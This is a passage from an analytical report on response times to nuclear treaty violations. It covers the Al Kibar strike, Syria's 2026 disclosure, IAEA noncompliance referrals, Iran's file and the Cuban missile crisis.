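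| Starting point | Date | Time to the oil suspension (November 2002) | Time without an effective response (to early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of interest in enrichment | 1999 | 3 to 4 years | About 27 years |
| Powell knows of the intelligence judgment | By the end of July 2002 | Under 4 months | 24 years 4 months |
| Kelly confronts North Korea | Early October 2002 | About 6 weeks | 24 years 2 months |
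| Hecker sees the centrifuges | November 2010 | Not applicable | 16 years |

Detection came by the end of July 2002, so the response lag is more than 24 years and 4 months. A skeptic who rejects the 2002 intelligence could count from Hecker's visit and still get 16 years. North Korea maintains that it is outside the NPT and that the IAEA has no right to interfere. But Security Council resolutions also forbid the enrichment, so leaving the treaty did not end North Korea's obligations.

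## Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel had firmly identified the reactor only about six months earlier. This was a very fast response compared with the response to North Korea's enrichment program, which no government has managed to stop in more than 24 years. But there had been signs of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea since the late 1990s, and by the time anyone recognized the reactor, Syria had nearly finished it.

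Syria belonged to the NPT, which allowed it to have a reactor but not to keep it secret. *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008) pointed out that Syria had to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility to the agency. The violation therefore began when Syria planned the reactor without reporting it. The United States dated the start of the project to 2001, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

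### Years of scattered signs

In remarks reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA at the time of the strike, said the agency had known since the late 1990s that North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work. The CIA had also identified the building at Al Kibar as suspicious from satellite images, though Hayden did not say when. Syria had added walls and roof sections that hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* describes another hint, the deaths of Syrian technicians in a 2004 explosion in North Korea. None of this showed that Syria was building a reactor.

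Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, and David Siman-Tov give the Israeli account in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, published in 2018 by INSS, an Israeli research institute. In the early 2000s Israel had sparse and tenuous information about Syria and was focused mostly on Iran's nuclear program. Military intelligence nevertheless set up a team to look for nuclear programs in neighboring countries. The team raised the possibility of a reactor near the Euphrates, and analysts later found a suspicious building and identified people who might be running the project. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, then carried out operations in Europe that helped confirm the suspicion. Around March 2007 Israel obtained photographs that left little doubt that the building was a reactor.

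| Starting point | Date | Time to the strike (September 2007) | Time to the IAEA's noncompliance finding (June 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA knows of Syrian and North Korean nuclear cooperation | Late 1990s | 8 to 10 years | 12 to 14 years |
| The reactor project begins | 2001 | About 6 years | About 10 years |
| Israel obtains the photographs | Around March 2007 | About 6 months | 4 years 3 months |
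| Israel briefs the White House | April 2007 | About 5 months | 4 years 2 months |

The photographs mark detection, so the detection lag was about six years and the response lag, measured to the strike, was about six months. Detection took up about nine-tenths of the time between the start of the project and the strike.

Both chronologies come from officials defending their agencies' work. Lewis wrote that Hayden's version was full of the CIA's heroism and good judgment, and that such accounts made him suspicious. Yadlin was answering Israeli critics who called the late discovery an intelligence failure. He and Siman-Tov reply that it would have been a failure only if the reactor had already been running or Syria had already had a full military nuclear capability. Even by this generous standard, a few more months of ignorance might have meant failure. Hayden, however, thought the CIA would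 soon have recognized the reactor without foreign help, because in the spring of 2007 Syria laid pipes to the river for a massive cooling system.

### The argument in Washington

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, described the reactor to Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser. CIA analysts began working overtime on the case that month. They considered whether the building might be a power station or water treatment plant, and rejected both ideas. They also looked hard at whether North Korea might be building the reactor for itself, as a secret replacement for the one at Yongbyon that it had promised to shut down, but they continued to think the reactor was for a Syrian program.

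The two governments shared all their information and agreed on the facts, according to Yadlin and Siman-Tov, but disagreed about what to do. Israel wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. American analysts had found no weapons work to go with it, and even with a finished reactor, Syria would still have needed a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, a warhead, and a missile to carry it. Bush's advisers therefore debated taking the evidence to the IAEA and the UN instead.

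Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the defense secretary, opposed an attack by either the United States or Israel. American forces were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Rice and Gates feared that Israel might drag the United States into a third war. American intelligence officials also doubted that the Israeli army could cope with a war against Syria after its poor performance in Lebanon the year before.

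The mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons discouraged the United States from acting against the Syrian reactor, even though the evidence this time was sound. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that this mistake constrained Bush because the intelligence agencies would not cooperate with another major military operation that rested mainly on their own reporting.

Israel decided to act alone. Under the "Begin Doctrine", named after the prime minister who ordered an attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Israel does not allow hostile countries in the region to acquire nuclear weapons. Israel had therefore come closer to choosing its response in advance, as Koch and colleagues recommend, than the United States had over Krasnoyarsk or the 9M729, though it still had to decide whether this attack was worth the risk.

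Israel also saved time by skipping two stages that had taken years in the earlier cases. Before the strike, nobody complained to Syria or published a finding that Syria could dispute. American officials made their accusation in April 2008, after the reactor was gone. The drawback was that no outsider could check the evidence while the building was still standing.

### Why the reactor's start-up set the deadline

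The Al Kibar reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, gas for cooling and natural uranium for fuel. Natural uranium is only weakly radioactive, but once a reactor starts, uranium atoms split into intensely radioactive fragments that build up in the fuel along with plutonium. An attack before start-up would scatter little more than concrete, steel and graphite, but a later one could break open the fuel and spread the fragments across the surrounding country and into a nearby river that flows into Iraq.

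A reactor like Yongbyon's takes about a year to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Diplomats therefore probably had at least a year after start-up to persuade Syria to shut the reactor down, but Israel's air force had to strike before start-up if it wanted to avoid releasing radioactive material. This difference helps explain how two governments with the same evidence could disagree about whether there was time for diplomacy.

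A deadline of this kind depends on the violator's progress, so the violator can bring it closer by working faster, and other governments have to estimate it from the outside. At Krasnoyarsk, American estimates of when the radar would start operating were years too early. At Al Kibar, analysts could watch Syria connect the cooling system, and Hayden said that by late summer they judged the reactor "could be nearing operation".

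Later evidence suggests that Israel's estimate of how soon the reactor could start was about right. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi said in September 2026 that the reactor had been almost complete and that Syria had only to load the fuel, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026). By then, inspectors had found 55 metric tons of uranium fuel rods in Syria. The reactor might have started within weeks if those rods were ready in September 2007, but Israel had more time than it thought if Syria made some of them later.

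### What happened when the IAEA was told

The United States gave the IAEA its information on April 24, 2008, more than seven months after the strike and about a year after Dagan's briefing. Inspectors reached Al Kibar in June. Within about seven weeks of the bombing, Syria had already removed much of the equipment, buried the rest and leveled the site.

Syria said the building had been a military facility connected with missiles. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. Syria also said the pumps on the Euphrates supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers away. The IAEA found that the pumps were not connected to that plant until Syria laid a pipe after the bombing.

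After the June visit, Syria stopped cooperating on the substance of the case. It would not let inspectors return to the site or see the debris, and it kept them out of three other places possibly connected to the reactor. Syria argued that it did not have to provide any more information about military sites. The IAEA replied that safeguards agreements do not exempt military sites, but its inspectors could not force their way in.

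In May 2011 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The evidence included the building's dimensions and the capacity of the pumps, which matched the cooling needs of a reactor as powerful as Yongbyon's. On June 9 the Board of Governors found Syria in noncompliance and referred it to the Security Council. The secretary-general forwarded the resolution a week later (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General*, 2011), but the Council took no action.

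The IAEA took more than three years to reach a finding. If it had received the evidence in April 2007 and worked at the same pace, its inspectors would have arrived that June, and its Board would have made the finding in mid-2010. Syria could have been running the reactor for more than two years by then.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the IAEA. An intact reactor is much easier to identify than rubble, and ElBaradei complained with good reason that the agency had received the evidence too late to establish the facts. Early disclosure might have embarrassed Syria into stopping work. But Syria could also have kept the inspectors out, as it did at the three related sites, or declared the reactor and run it under safeguards. Even a quick finding would only have sent the case to the Board and the Security Council, and neither could be sure of ending the project before the reactor started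 up.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The IAEA's investigation stayed open until Syria's government changed. Inspectors took samples at three related sites in 2024, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained uranium from human activity. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In June 2025, Syria's transitional president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access to the suspected sites.

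On July 17, 2026, Syria told the IAEA about nuclear material at a site it had never declared. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the disclosure followed American diplomacy with Syria and Israel, and that Israel and the United States had been closely watching one storage site, known as "Site 99", for two years. Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, according to a confidential IAEA document described in Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026).

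The IAEA confirmed that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel itself. Syrian and IAEA experts have begun digging out the remains, and by the end of August they had uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. Grossi thought it "very possible" that Assad's officials had set off explosions there to obstruct an investigation (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

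Syria has since supplied the design information and material accounts that the Board requested in 2011. *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, reports that the uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA supervision and that a memorandum signed on July 29 sets out a plan for peaceful uses of nuclear technology. On September 9 the Board ended the finding of noncompliance by consensus, the same day it referred Iran to the Security Council. The agency had failed to resolve its questions for 18 years, then did so less than seven weeks after Syria's letter. The long delay was therefore due much more to Syria's refusal to cooperate than to the inspectors' methods.

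Some questions remain open. Farrey's statement to the Board, *Syria* (2026), says Britain wants to know where the uranium came from. Grossi said nobody had asked him to pursue the alleged North Korean connection further. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), the European Union urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access.

The new evidence does not fully settle the American doubts of 2007 either. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw "no evidence of any weapons programme" and suggested that Syria may have meant to make plutonium for North Korea, Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. CIA analysts had examined a similar idea before the strike. But the IAEA linked one of the related sites to "planned reprocessing activities" (separating plutonium from used fuel), as quoted in the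 Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Syria evidently intended to extract the plutonium, though with a plant only planned, it was still some way from a bomb. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", Murphy (2026) reported in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

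### Legality and the risk of war

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's authorization. Israel had no authorization, and Syria had not attacked it. Some lawyers extend self-defense to attacks that are about to happen, but an unfueled reactor with no separation plant is hard to describe as an imminent attack. ElBaradei said that Israel had "violated the rules of international law" (Benhorin, *Elbaradei*). *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, shows that Iran was still asking for Israel to be held accountable when the Board closed the Syrian file.

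The best argument for the strike is that if Israel had waited until a Syrian nuclear attack was close, the reactor would have been running for a year or more, and bombing it could have contaminated the region. A legal test that requires an imminent attack is therefore a poor fit when the deadline for bombing safely falls years before the attack. But the same argument would justify any government's bombing of an unfinished facility based on secret evidence. The evidence about Al Kibar was right, but four years earlier the American and British governments had been just as sure about Iraq's weapons and were wrong.

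The strike carried a serious risk of war, since Syria bordered Israel and had ballistic missiles. Yadlin and his colleagues thought Assad would hold back if he had "room for denial". If Israel kept quiet, he would not have to admit to Syrians that he had failed to defend the reactor, or to other governments that he had broken the NPT. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018, and Syria did not retaliate. Their prediction was correct, but one peaceful outcome does not show how large the risk was.

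The silence that reduced this risk also damaged the investigation. Syria used the months before the American disclosure to clear the site, and the IAEA later regretted that a great deal of information had been lost. Going to the IAEA first would have increased the risk, because a public accusation would have left Assad much less room for denial if Israel had then attacked. Israel therefore could not easily have tried the international procedure first and kept the option of a quiet strike.

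Brookings noted in 2013 that, because of the strike, nobody had to worry about Islamic radicals capturing a reactor during Syria's civil war. Israel could not have foreseen that benefit in 2007, but in hindsight it helps justify the decision.

### Whether the strike was an international response

The strike canceled the advantage Syria had gained from the violation, so it counts as an effective response, with a lag of about six months. It did not end the violation, because Syria kept the undeclared uranium for almost 19 more years, until it wrote to the IAEA in July 2026. Without a reactor the fuel was of little use for weapons, but Syria might have sold it or used it in another reactor. If an effective response requires full compliance, the lag was more than 19 years.

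The strike is harder to call an international response. Israel told the United States about the reactor but did not inform the IAEA or ask the Security Council to act. Israel has never joined the NPT, so it had not accepted the rule that Syria broke, and many governments believe it has nuclear weapons. The response also depended on one neighbor's abilities and interests. If Syria had built the reactor somewhere Israel could not reach or did not care about, the matter would have gone through the procedure that began in April 2008.

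That procedure produced a correct finding after three years, but full disclosure took 18 and came only after Assad had lost power. Farrey told the Board that the nonproliferation system can resolve even the oldest cases "when States engage constructively". Assad's government never did, which matches Roberts's earlier observation that compliance has rarely returned without a change of regime.

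## The record of IAEA noncompliance findings and Security Council referrals

The IAEA's Board of Governors has found six countries in noncompliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It reported all six to the Security Council, between about two months and about seven years after the first evidence.

### How a case reaches the Security Council

*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) found that no case had exactly followed the path set out in the IAEA Statute, from inspectors to the Director General, then the Board of Governors, then the Security Council. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, interviewed current and former agency staff and describes a longer process, much of it unwritten.

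A noncompliance case can start when more than 100 grams of nuclear material are missing from a plant's accounts, which inspectors call a discrepancy. They first try to resolve it on site with the plant's operator or a local official. If they can't, they report it to their superiors in Vienna. The head of the safeguards department gives the Director General a list of such problems every month. Most have ordinary causes, such as broken equipment.

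The agency's staff, the Secretariat, then asks the state for explanations, documents or access to more places. The Director General may call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. Quiet inquiries spare an innocent state embarrassment and let a careless one correct its records. They can also take a long time, because the Director General decides when to involve the Board.

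Before acting, the Board usually hears a briefing from technical staff and receives a written report. It prefers to decide by consensus. The standard safeguards agreement obliges it to give the accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, so it often asks for more inspections and another report. In difficult cases that report tends to come at the next regular meeting. The Board has only four of those a year, so each decision to wait can add about three months.

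The Board also has some freedom over whether to refer a case. The Statute says it "shall" report noncompliance to the Security Council, while the standard safeguards agreement says it "may" do so when the agency cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department until 2005, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Statute obliges the Board to refer a case once it has found noncompliance, though it sets no deadline.

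The Council can then ignore the referral, issue a statement through its president, or pass a resolution that asks for cooperation, imposes sanctions or authorizes force.

### A time goal for detection but not for response

The IAEA sets time goals for detecting diverted material based on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors aim to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth within one month, since a state could make weapon parts from it in days or weeks. The goal is three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, because the state would first have to extract it. The goal is one year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

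No similar goal exists for the response. If inspectors noticed missing plutonium at the end of the month, the state could have made it into a weapon before the Director General wrote a letter about it. Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty required both detection and response to happen before a violation had time to matter. Under the IAEA's goals, detection alone can take nearly all of that time.

The goals are also of little help against undeclared material and plants, which figured in all the most serious cases.

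### Eight findings

The dates in this table come mainly from Findlay's study and the Board documents listed by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council's work. "First evidence" means the first specific evidence to become public or reach the IAEA.

| Case | First evidence | Finding | Referral (time since first evidence) | First Council resolution on the nuclear case | Outcome |
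|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | April 1991 | July 18, 1991 | July 18, 1991 (3 months) | April 8, 1991, before the finding | Inspectors dismantled the program; related sanctions ended in December 2010 |
| Romania | Late April 1992 | June 17, 1992 | July 2, 1992, for information only (2 months) | None | Romania had already corrected the breach |
| North Korea | June 1992 | April 1, 1993 | April 1, 1993 (10 months) | May 11, 1993 | Plutonium freeze from 1994 to 2002 |
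| North Korea | October 2002 | February 12, 2003 | February 12, 2003 (4 months) | October 14, 2006, after a nuclear test | Unresolved |
| Libya | December 19, 2003 | March 2004 | March 2004, for information only (3 months) | None | Libya gave up its program; routine inspections since 2008 |
| Iran | August 14, 2002 | September 24, 2005 | February 4, 2006 (3 years 5 months) | July 31, 2006 | Limits agreed in 2015, which later broke down |
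| Syria | April 24, 2008 | June 9, 2011 | June 9, 2011 (3 years 1 month) | None | The Board ended the finding on September 9, 2026 |
| Iran | 2019 | June 12, 2025 | September 9, 2026 (about 7 years) | None reported by late November 2026 | Unresolved |

Most of the quick referrals had unusual causes. Romania's new government asked for an inspection after discovering that the previous regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. Libya renounced its weapons programs before the agency knew much about them. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council had ordered inspections there before the Board took up the case.

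Even in Iraq, the inspectors were slow to recognize the violations. David Kay, one of the early inspectors, recalled that the first team's report would have said the Iraqis "have nothing". The second inspection uncovered major undeclared work, so the agency never issued the first report separately.

Iraq's case took much longer to close than to open. By 1997 the agency had concluded that Iraq no longer had a secret nuclear weapons program, and Hans Blix, then its Director General, privately suggested that the Council could treat nuclear disarmament as complete. The United States resisted because it didn't want to give other Council members an argument for lifting sanctions. The Council did not end the agency's special mandate in Iraq until June 2007. Other accused governments could reasonably conclude that even if they cooperated, relief might take years.

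### North Korea's plutonium, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's first case moved faster than any other in which the accused state denied wrongdoing and had not recently lost a war. On May 4, 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. Inspectors arrived three weeks later and took samples of the plutonium that North Korea said it had produced. Separating plutonium removes americium, which then slowly builds up again as the plutonium decays, so a laboratory can estimate the date of the last separation from the amount of americium in a sample. The results did not fit North Korea's account and pointed to at least one earlier, undeclared round of separation.

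The inspectors' first findings differed from North Korea's declaration by only 60 grams of plutonium, about a hundredth of the amount in a bomb and less than the IAEA's threshold for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more plutonium. The safeguards staff agreed after considerable debate. A strict rule based on the threshold would have delayed the case.

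Blix tried persuasion first. The Secretariat held several rounds of talks with North Korean officials in Vienna and asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites, a term that sounded less threatening than "inspections". The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated, but North Korea refused proper access.

In a closed session on February 22, 1993, the Board saw American satellite images of a trench running from the reprocessing laboratory to a buried waste tank. The United States had never before shared intelligence with the Board in this way. Within days, the Board unanimously called on North Korea to admit inspectors to the two sites. North Korea instead announced on March 12 that it would leave the NPT. On April 1, the Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to find North Korea in noncompliance and refer it to the Council.

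The Board decided less than six weeks after seeing the images. North Korea's outright refusal of access made the decision easier, because the Board had little cooperation left to lose.

But the Council moved more slowly than the Board. It began with a mild statement and passed a resolution on May 11. China opposed demanding compliance, so the Council only "called upon" North Korea to comply. In June 1994 North Korea unloaded a large amount of fuel from its Yongbyon reactor, which frustrated the agency's efforts to verify its past production. The Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

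North Korea froze its plutonium program in October 1994, 18 months after the referral, under the Agreed Framework rather than through Security Council action. The IAEA never established how much plutonium the country had separated before inspections began.

### Iran, from Natanz to the Security Council

On August 14, 2002, an Iranian opposition group told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The United States had reportedly already briefed the IAEA, and several governments had been hinting to the agency about undeclared work since the early 1990s. Iran agreed to an inspection in October 2002 but put it off until late February 2003.

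Iran then admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant but argued that it did not have to declare the plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Every other state with a comparable arrangement had accepted a newer rule that required notice as soon as it planned a facility. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium for enrichment without declaring it, which the 180-day rule did not excuse.

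The Bush administration wanted the Board to find Iran in noncompliance in June 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as IAEA director general, said the agency needed more time to verify the facts. In November he reported that Iran had committed "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, but avoided the word "noncompliance". *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) explains that the agency's lawyers saw no difference in meaning between the two terms. The choice of term mattered politically because Washington hoped that the word "noncompliance" would trigger a referral to the Security Council.

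Meanwhile Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In October 2003 Iran promised to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections under an Additional Protocol. Goldschmidt writes that the three governments were understood to be offering not to seek a referral in November 2003. Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges in mid-2004, then agreed to a more carefully defined suspension in November 2004. This time the Europeans explicitly promised not to support a referral while the suspension lasted. The Board received no written report on Iran during the first half of 2005.

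This arrangement collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005. The new government removed IAEA seals and restarted uranium conversion, which turns uranium into the compound centrifuges use. On September 24 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but postponed the referral. In November it postponed again to await Iran's answer to a Russian offer to enrich uranium for Iran in Russia. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing seals at Natanz. The Board voted for referral on February 4.

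In July 2006, almost four years after the exposure of Natanz, the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. It imposed sanctions in December.

### South Korea and Egypt

While the Board was considering Iran, it received reports on two other countries that had hidden nuclear work. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a government institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of earlier experiments, including one that separated plutonium. The government said it had not known of or authorized the work.

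ElBaradei called South Korea's failures to report the experiments "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed in November 2004 but passed no resolution and made no finding of noncompliance. Its chair noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. South Korea had cooperated, and had lobbied hard in Washington against a referral that would put it in the same category as North Korea and Iran.

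Egypt's case began when agency staff noticed unreported nuclear work described in scientific publications. In February 2005 ElBaradei reported "repeated failures" to declare materials and facilities, some of them 15 to 40 years old. ElBaradei, an Egyptian, attributed the failures to sloppiness and neglect. The Board again endorsed a summary by its chair and made no finding of noncompliance.

The small quantities do not explain these decisions well, because the Board had reported Romania to the Council over 100 milligrams of plutonium, half the weight of South Korea's enriched uranium. Romania's new government was happy to expose the old regime, while South Korea was an American ally trying to avoid embarrassment. Goldschmidt adds that South Korea had refused to let inspectors visit its laser center in 2002 and 2003, which makes its disclosure look less voluntary.

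The Board could report a violation to the Security Council without seeking punishment. It had reported Libya "for information purposes only", and the Council responded by welcoming Libya's cooperation. The Board made no finding of noncompliance against South Korea or Egypt, which gave Iran grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

### Whether delay bought cooperation

Goldschmidt argues that the Board's inconsistency weakens the whole system, and that the South Korean decision was at least partly political. The Board's voting record offers some support for this. Of its 35 members, 31 voted for the finding against Iraq in 1991, 28 for the first one against North Korea, 22 for the one against Iran in 2005, and 17 for the one against Syria. Findlay reads this decline as a sign of growing politicization, but also suggests that later cases were technically harder and the evidence more ambiguous.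 The decline has also not been continuous, since 23 members voted to refer Iran in September 2026.

In 2009 Goldschmidt proposed changes that would settle some of these questions in advance:

- The Board would treat any special report on a single country as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General stated otherwise.
- The Security Council would pass a standing resolution requiring any state that the Board found in noncompliance, and that did not fully cooperate, to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation.
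- Another standing resolution would apply to a state that announced its withdrawal from the NPT after such a finding. The Council would treat the announcement as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to surrender the nuclear materials and equipment it had received under safeguards.

The permanent members might accept such rules more easily before one of their allies is accused. But the proposals would probably have done little to shorten Iran's case. More than three years of the delay came before the Board found Iran in noncompliance, and Goldschmidt's proposal would still let the Board decline to make such a finding. The standing resolution would have required Iran to suspend enrichment in September 2005, ten months before the Security Council demanded it in July 2006, but Iran ignored that demand.

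Defenders of the delay say it secured cooperation. ElBaradei feared that too much pressure would drive Iran out of the NPT, as had just happened with North Korea. The failure to prevent the invasion of Iraq had also affected him deeply, and his sympathizers say he wanted to give diplomacy more time. Findlay doesn't share all of ElBaradei's judgments, but he opposes automatic referral because each case has been different and officials need room to find solutions that nobody foresaw.

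Iran did cooperate. It suspended much of its enrichment work for part of this period, and the wider inspections gave the agency a great deal of new information. As soon as the Board voted for referral, Iran said it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, so the threat seems to have achieved more than the referral itself. ElBaradei made a similar but smaller threat to Egypt, which had sent an angry letter after inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there. He warned that he would take the matter to the Board, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

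However, the delay did not produce a settlement, and Iran had an incentive to offer just enough cooperation to postpone the next vote. It is also far from clear that an early referral would have worked better, because the Council was bitterly divided over Iraq in 2003. Even John Bolton, the American official who pushed hardest for a referral, later wrote, "I wasn't confident about the Security Council." On balance, waiting seems to have gained about two years of better access and a partial halt to enrichment, at a time when a referral offered little.

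### Iran's file since 2006

Iran kept enriching uranium despite the Council's sanctions. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with six powers and the European Union, accepting wider inspections and agreeing to shut down most of its working centrifuges and send most of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for sanctions relief. The main limits took effect in January 2016, 13 years and 5 months after the exposure of Natanz. They canceled much of the advantage Iran had gained by hiding its program, so they count as an effective response for as long as they lasted. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

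The 2015 settlement also left questions about Iran's past work on weapons unanswered. The Board closed its investigation that December, although the agency had not been able to verify everything and Iran had not fully cooperated. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. From June 2020 the Board passed a series of resolutions calling for answers, but none contained a formal finding of noncompliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

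On May 31, 2025, the agency reported that three of four suspected sites had belonged to a secret nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. On June 12 the Board found Iran in noncompliance. TVC News' *International Atomic Energy Agency board says Iran in breach of obligations* quotes the resolution, which cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities. Iran was still refusing to explain the work, some of which was more than 20 years old.

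Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Israel could hardly have prepared such a campaign overnight, so its planning must have begun before the vote. The finding may have influenced the timing of the attack or made it easier to justify to other governments, but the dates alone don't establish either.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it ended the inspections there. Iran had told the IAEA on June 12 about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for June 13. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency acknowledging in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

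In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). UN sanctions returned in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 agreement. Another war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, after governments had used both sanctions and force.

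At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV. The ambassador had a point about how the inspections ended, but Iran had left the agency's questions about undeclared sites unanswered for years before the bombing, and it chose to keep inspectors away from the damaged plants afterwards.

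Iran says it will resume full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allow, but will not discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reported for the Associated Press that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 war and had been unable to check Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

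## Unusually fast responses to detected weapons programs

Governments have occasionally got a result within weeks of discovering a weapons program. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba 13 days after American analysts found them, and South Africa promised not to test a nuclear device 17 days after a Soviet warning. Neither case was strictly a violation, because no treaty barred the missiles from Cuba and South Africa had not joined the NPT. In the other three cases, Taiwan, Libya and Syria broke commitments. All five responses look slower when counted from governments' earlier suspicions, and in most cases part of the program survived.

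### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. Soviet officials told the Kennedy administration that they were sending only defensive weapons, and in September Kennedy warned publicly that he would not accept offensive ones.

On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba, and analysts identified medium-range missiles the next day. Kennedy and a small group of advisers spent six days debating in secret whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. On October 22 he announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed on October 28.

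Kennedy and Khrushchev both gained something from the settlement. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Because Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that Americans could count them from the air.

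John McCone, the CIA director, had argued since August 10 that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba, but an official intelligence estimate of September 19 judged this unlikely. For more than five weeks before October 14, the administration kept its U-2s to short passes over the edges of the island, partly because it feared Soviet air defenses would shoot one down. As a result, the United States detected the missiles very late. By October 28 the CIA judged that all 24 medium-range launchers were ready to fire. Kennedy had wanted the missiles out before then, but the Soviet Union gained from them only while they stayed in Cuba, so a response could still cancel the gain.

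American officials also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 nuclear warheads for shorter-range weapons. Moscow withdrew the warheads by early December for its own reasons, and the United States learned of them only about 30 years later.

### South Africa's test site, 1977

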